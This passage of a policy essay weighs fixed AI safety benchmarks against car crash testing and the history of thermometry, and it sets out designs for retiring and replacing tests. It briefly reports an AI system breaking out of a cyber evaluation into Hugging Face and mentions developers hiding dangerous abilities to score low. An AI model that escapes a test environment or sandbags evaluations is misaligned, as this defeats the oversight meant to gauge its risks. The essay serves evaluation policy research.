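These incidents show that delay can cause harm, but they are weak evidence for a fixed capability benchmark. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a cyber evaluation, so the developer was already testing for hacking ability. It had failed to isolate the test and was slow to notice what the system was doing. Rules on containment and monitoring would have addressed both failures, while a compulsory hacking test without such rules could have led to more break-ins. A test of whether agents stay within their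 instructions would be more relevant, and Hassabis suggests looking for attempts to get around safety guardrails.

The government's response to cyber risks is better evidence for fixing benchmarks now. Axios reported in July that officials had improvised regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If governments are going to restrict models in an emergency anyway, they will probably make better decisions with a test they chose and tried beforehand.

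### Crash tests and cars built to pass them

Supporters of early rules can point to car safety, where governments began with crude measures and improved them. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes how the industry first concentrated on drivers, through education, licences and laws against drunk driving, then turned to the "crashworthiness" of the car when accidents kept increasing.

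Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which grew out of the act, estimated that car safety measures saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. This figure covers much more than crash tests.

The agency's first public crash ratings, in the late 1970s, covered only a head-on crash into a flat barrier at 35 miles an hour. It added side crashes in the 1990s and rollovers in the early 2000s. In Europe, the idea of a safe car came to include protecting the pedestrians and cyclists it might hit.

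Carmakers changed their cars in response to the tests, as governments wanted. A car that protects a dummy in a collision will usually protect a person in a similar one. But carmakers sometimes improved only the part of the car that was tested. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, started testing crashes at the front corner on the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating for the driver's side, and only one would have earned the same rating. It added a passenger-side test in 2017.

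Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

The car analogy therefore works fairly well for tests of safeguards. A developer that trains its model against known jailbreaks should get a model that at least resists those. The analogy works badly for tests of dangerous abilities, where the developer may want a low score and can get one by hiding the ability instead of removing it. AI systems also change faster than cars. The insurers' institute took five years to add the passenger's side to its test, and Taylor says that AI developers release new systems about every six months, so a similar gap could last for about ten releases.

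Weidinger and colleagues also stress that safety regulators learn from the harm products cause after release. Reports to an American database helped reveal that a COVID-19 vaccine could cause heart inflammation. Officials then issued a warning and changed the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. A government that fixed an AI test early would likewise need reports of real incidents to learn what the test had missed.

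### Thermometers that came before the theory

The history of the thermometer also shows how people fixed a temperature scale first and corrected it later. Granados Mateo retells it in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, drawing on *Inventing Temperature* (2004) by the philosopher Hasok Chang.

In 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee because the boiling-point marks on the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Jean-André De Luc, a Genevan natural philosopher, made the problem worse when he spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to remove the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled explosively. Scientists kept the boiling point as a reference but specified more precisely how to produce it. They eventually preferred to measure the temperature of the steam at a standard pressure.

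They also had to choose what to put in the thermometer. De Luc mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature of the mixture should be. According to lecture notes from NYU, an equal mixture should have read 40 on a scale where water freezes at 0 and boils at 80, but his mercury thermometer read 38.6. The calculation relied on assumptions about heat that nobody could check without a reliable thermometer.

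In the nineteenth century, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault asked only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. At high temperatures, mercury thermometers made of different kinds of glass differed by more than 5°C, while air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3°C. This was a good reason to prefer air thermometers, though it didn't prove they were right. Chang calls this kind of progress "epistemic iteration", which The HPS Podcast explains as starting from an imperfect position and using the results to correct it.

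Regnault's method is a strong argument for a common test. He could compare instruments of the same type only because several existed. Similarly, the gap between the British and American scores for GLM-5.2 became visible only because both reports used ExploitBench.

The history of thermometry supports adopting a common test for research more than it supports adopting a pass mark. Water doesn't change in response to being tested, so once scientists knew how to produce a fixed point, they could rely on it for decades. The official international temperature scale dates from 1927, and the current version, from 1990, replaced one from 1968. Once developers have trained on a benchmark, it isn't reliable even for comparing old models with new ones. Early thermometry also had lower stakes, because a one-degree change in the boiling point didn't take away anyone's right to sell a product.

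### Ways to replace a fixed test

The simplest way to fix a test without keeping it for too long is to number its versions. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines ten benchmarks into one index. When it moved the index to version 4.3 in September 2026, it rescored all the earlier models, according to Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory*. Rescoring keeps the results comparable, but it can be expensive. Weidinger and colleagues report that one run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours on advanced chips. A developer may also have withdrawn an old model, so nobody can test it again.

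A government can also give a test an expiry date, so that officials have to justify keeping it. San Joaquin and colleagues propose rules for retiring tests as well. Their seven grounds are:

- saturation
- contamination
- statistical bias, such as too many items with the same answer
- many wrong answers in the official key
- tasks that no longer matter
- assumptions that no longer hold
- words or labels that have changed their meaning

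One study found errors in 57 per cent of the virology questions it checked in MMLU, a general knowledge test. A test's owner can sometimes correct errors like these and keep the rest of the test, but usually has to drop the whole test if the task it measures no longer matters.

Under this proposal, a government body or the test's owner would assess the test, publish a report with reasons and a timetable, and notify users. Developers could appeal to a review board that includes independent experts. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that the EU AI Office keep a list of retired tests for dangerous abilities and tell developers to update their documents. They don't say what score counts as saturation or how many errors are too many, so whoever adopts the rules would have to decide.

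Another design keeps a core of fixed items and regularly replaces the rest. The core lets evaluators compare results from year to year, and the new items help them detect whether the core has leaked. If a model solves 90 per cent of the core but only 60 per cent of new tasks that should be equally hard, it was probably trained on the core. Hassabis's plan rotates more, with updates perhaps every quarter.

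A government could instead fix only the reporting format and let developers choose the test. Reuel and colleagues designed one such format, Evaluation Cards, which covers the test, the settings and the source of each score. STREAM and Every Eval Ever are other attempts to standardise reporting. The main danger is that fields will be left blank. Where developers and outsiders reported on the same thing, developers filled in none of the basic settings and outsiders filled in only 16.6 per cent. A format also can't stop a company from choosing an easy test.

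Finally, a government could adopt an industry benchmark. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. It had about 24,000 prompts, half of them hidden, in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons. MLCommons gave each model one of five grades, from "poor" to "excellent", mostly by comparing the model's share of bad answers with a reference system's. Buyers may find a grade easier to use than a percentage. But version 1.0 tested single exchanges, so it couldn't show whether an agent could break into a network. The consortium's members also include companies whose models it grades.

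| Design | Who must maintain it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered versions | The test's owner, with money to rerun old models | Companies quote whichever version flatters them |
| Expiry date | The agency that adopted the test | Officials renew it without looking, or it lapses with no successor |
| Retirement rules | An agency or panel that can overrule the owner | Appeals keep a dead test in force |
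| Fixed core with rotating items | A permanent team of task writers | The core leaks, or new items get easier or harder unnoticed |
| Fixed reporting format | A body that checks submissions | Blank fields and carefully chosen tests |
| Industry benchmark | The consortium, with an outside check on its grades | Members set grades that nearly all their models pass |

### A cyber benchmark with a 12-month life

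In a hypothetical example, a national institute adopts a cyber benchmark on 1 January 2027. Version 1 has 200 hidden break-in tasks, and any model that solves more than 60 per cent of them needs extra safeguards. The institute decides in advance that version 1 will expire on 31 December, that it will count as saturated once models from two developers each solve 85 per cent of the tasks, and that a named team must have version 2 ready by July.

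If the best score starts at 40 per cent and progress follows the 3.6-month doubling time used earlier, the score will pass 60 per cent after about 5 months and 85 per cent after about 13. Replacing the benchmark annually therefore looks reasonable, but the rule can't rely on the expiry date alone, because ExploitBench became saturated between July and September 2026.

The saturation point is well below 100 because the institute has to compare the two versions while models are still failing some tasks. In the statistical model described earlier, solving 122 tasks instead of 120 raises a model's estimated ability by 0.04. Solving 198 instead of 196 raises it by 0.70, about 17 times as much, so a little luck near a perfect score would distort the comparison.

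In September two models reach 86 and 88 per cent. The institute spends two weeks checking the transcripts for cheating, then runs five models on both versions of the benchmark. It publishes the results and its reasons, notifies developers, and switches to version 2 on 1 November. A developer can appeal to a board of outside experts, but the new version applies during the appeal.

The institute also has to convert the pass mark, because version 2 is harder. If the tasks within each version are equally difficult, and version 2 is harder by 1.2 on the ability scale, then

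logit(new score) = logit(old score) − 1.2

| Score on version 1 | Expected score on version 2 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 70% | 41% |
| 85% | 63% |
| 95% | 85% |

The equivalent pass mark on version 2 is 31 per cent. If the institute kept the mark at 60, it would exempt models that could have solved up to 83 per cent of version 1, so the harder test would weaken the rule. Five models may be too few for a precise conversion. If the real difference in difficulty were 1.0, the pass mark should be about 36. If version 2 covered a new kind of attack, no formula could convert the old mark, and the institute would need new evidence about what criminals could do at each score.

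Version 2 might also be late. If the safeguards rule lapsed when version 1 expired, developers would benefit from every delay and might appeal to prolong it. The institute could instead keep requiring safeguards for any model that solved more than 60 per cent of version 1, but stop exempting models with low scores. Developers would then have a reason to want version 2 finished. The institute would still need to pay people to write up to 200 new tasks every year, even when nothing had gone wrong.
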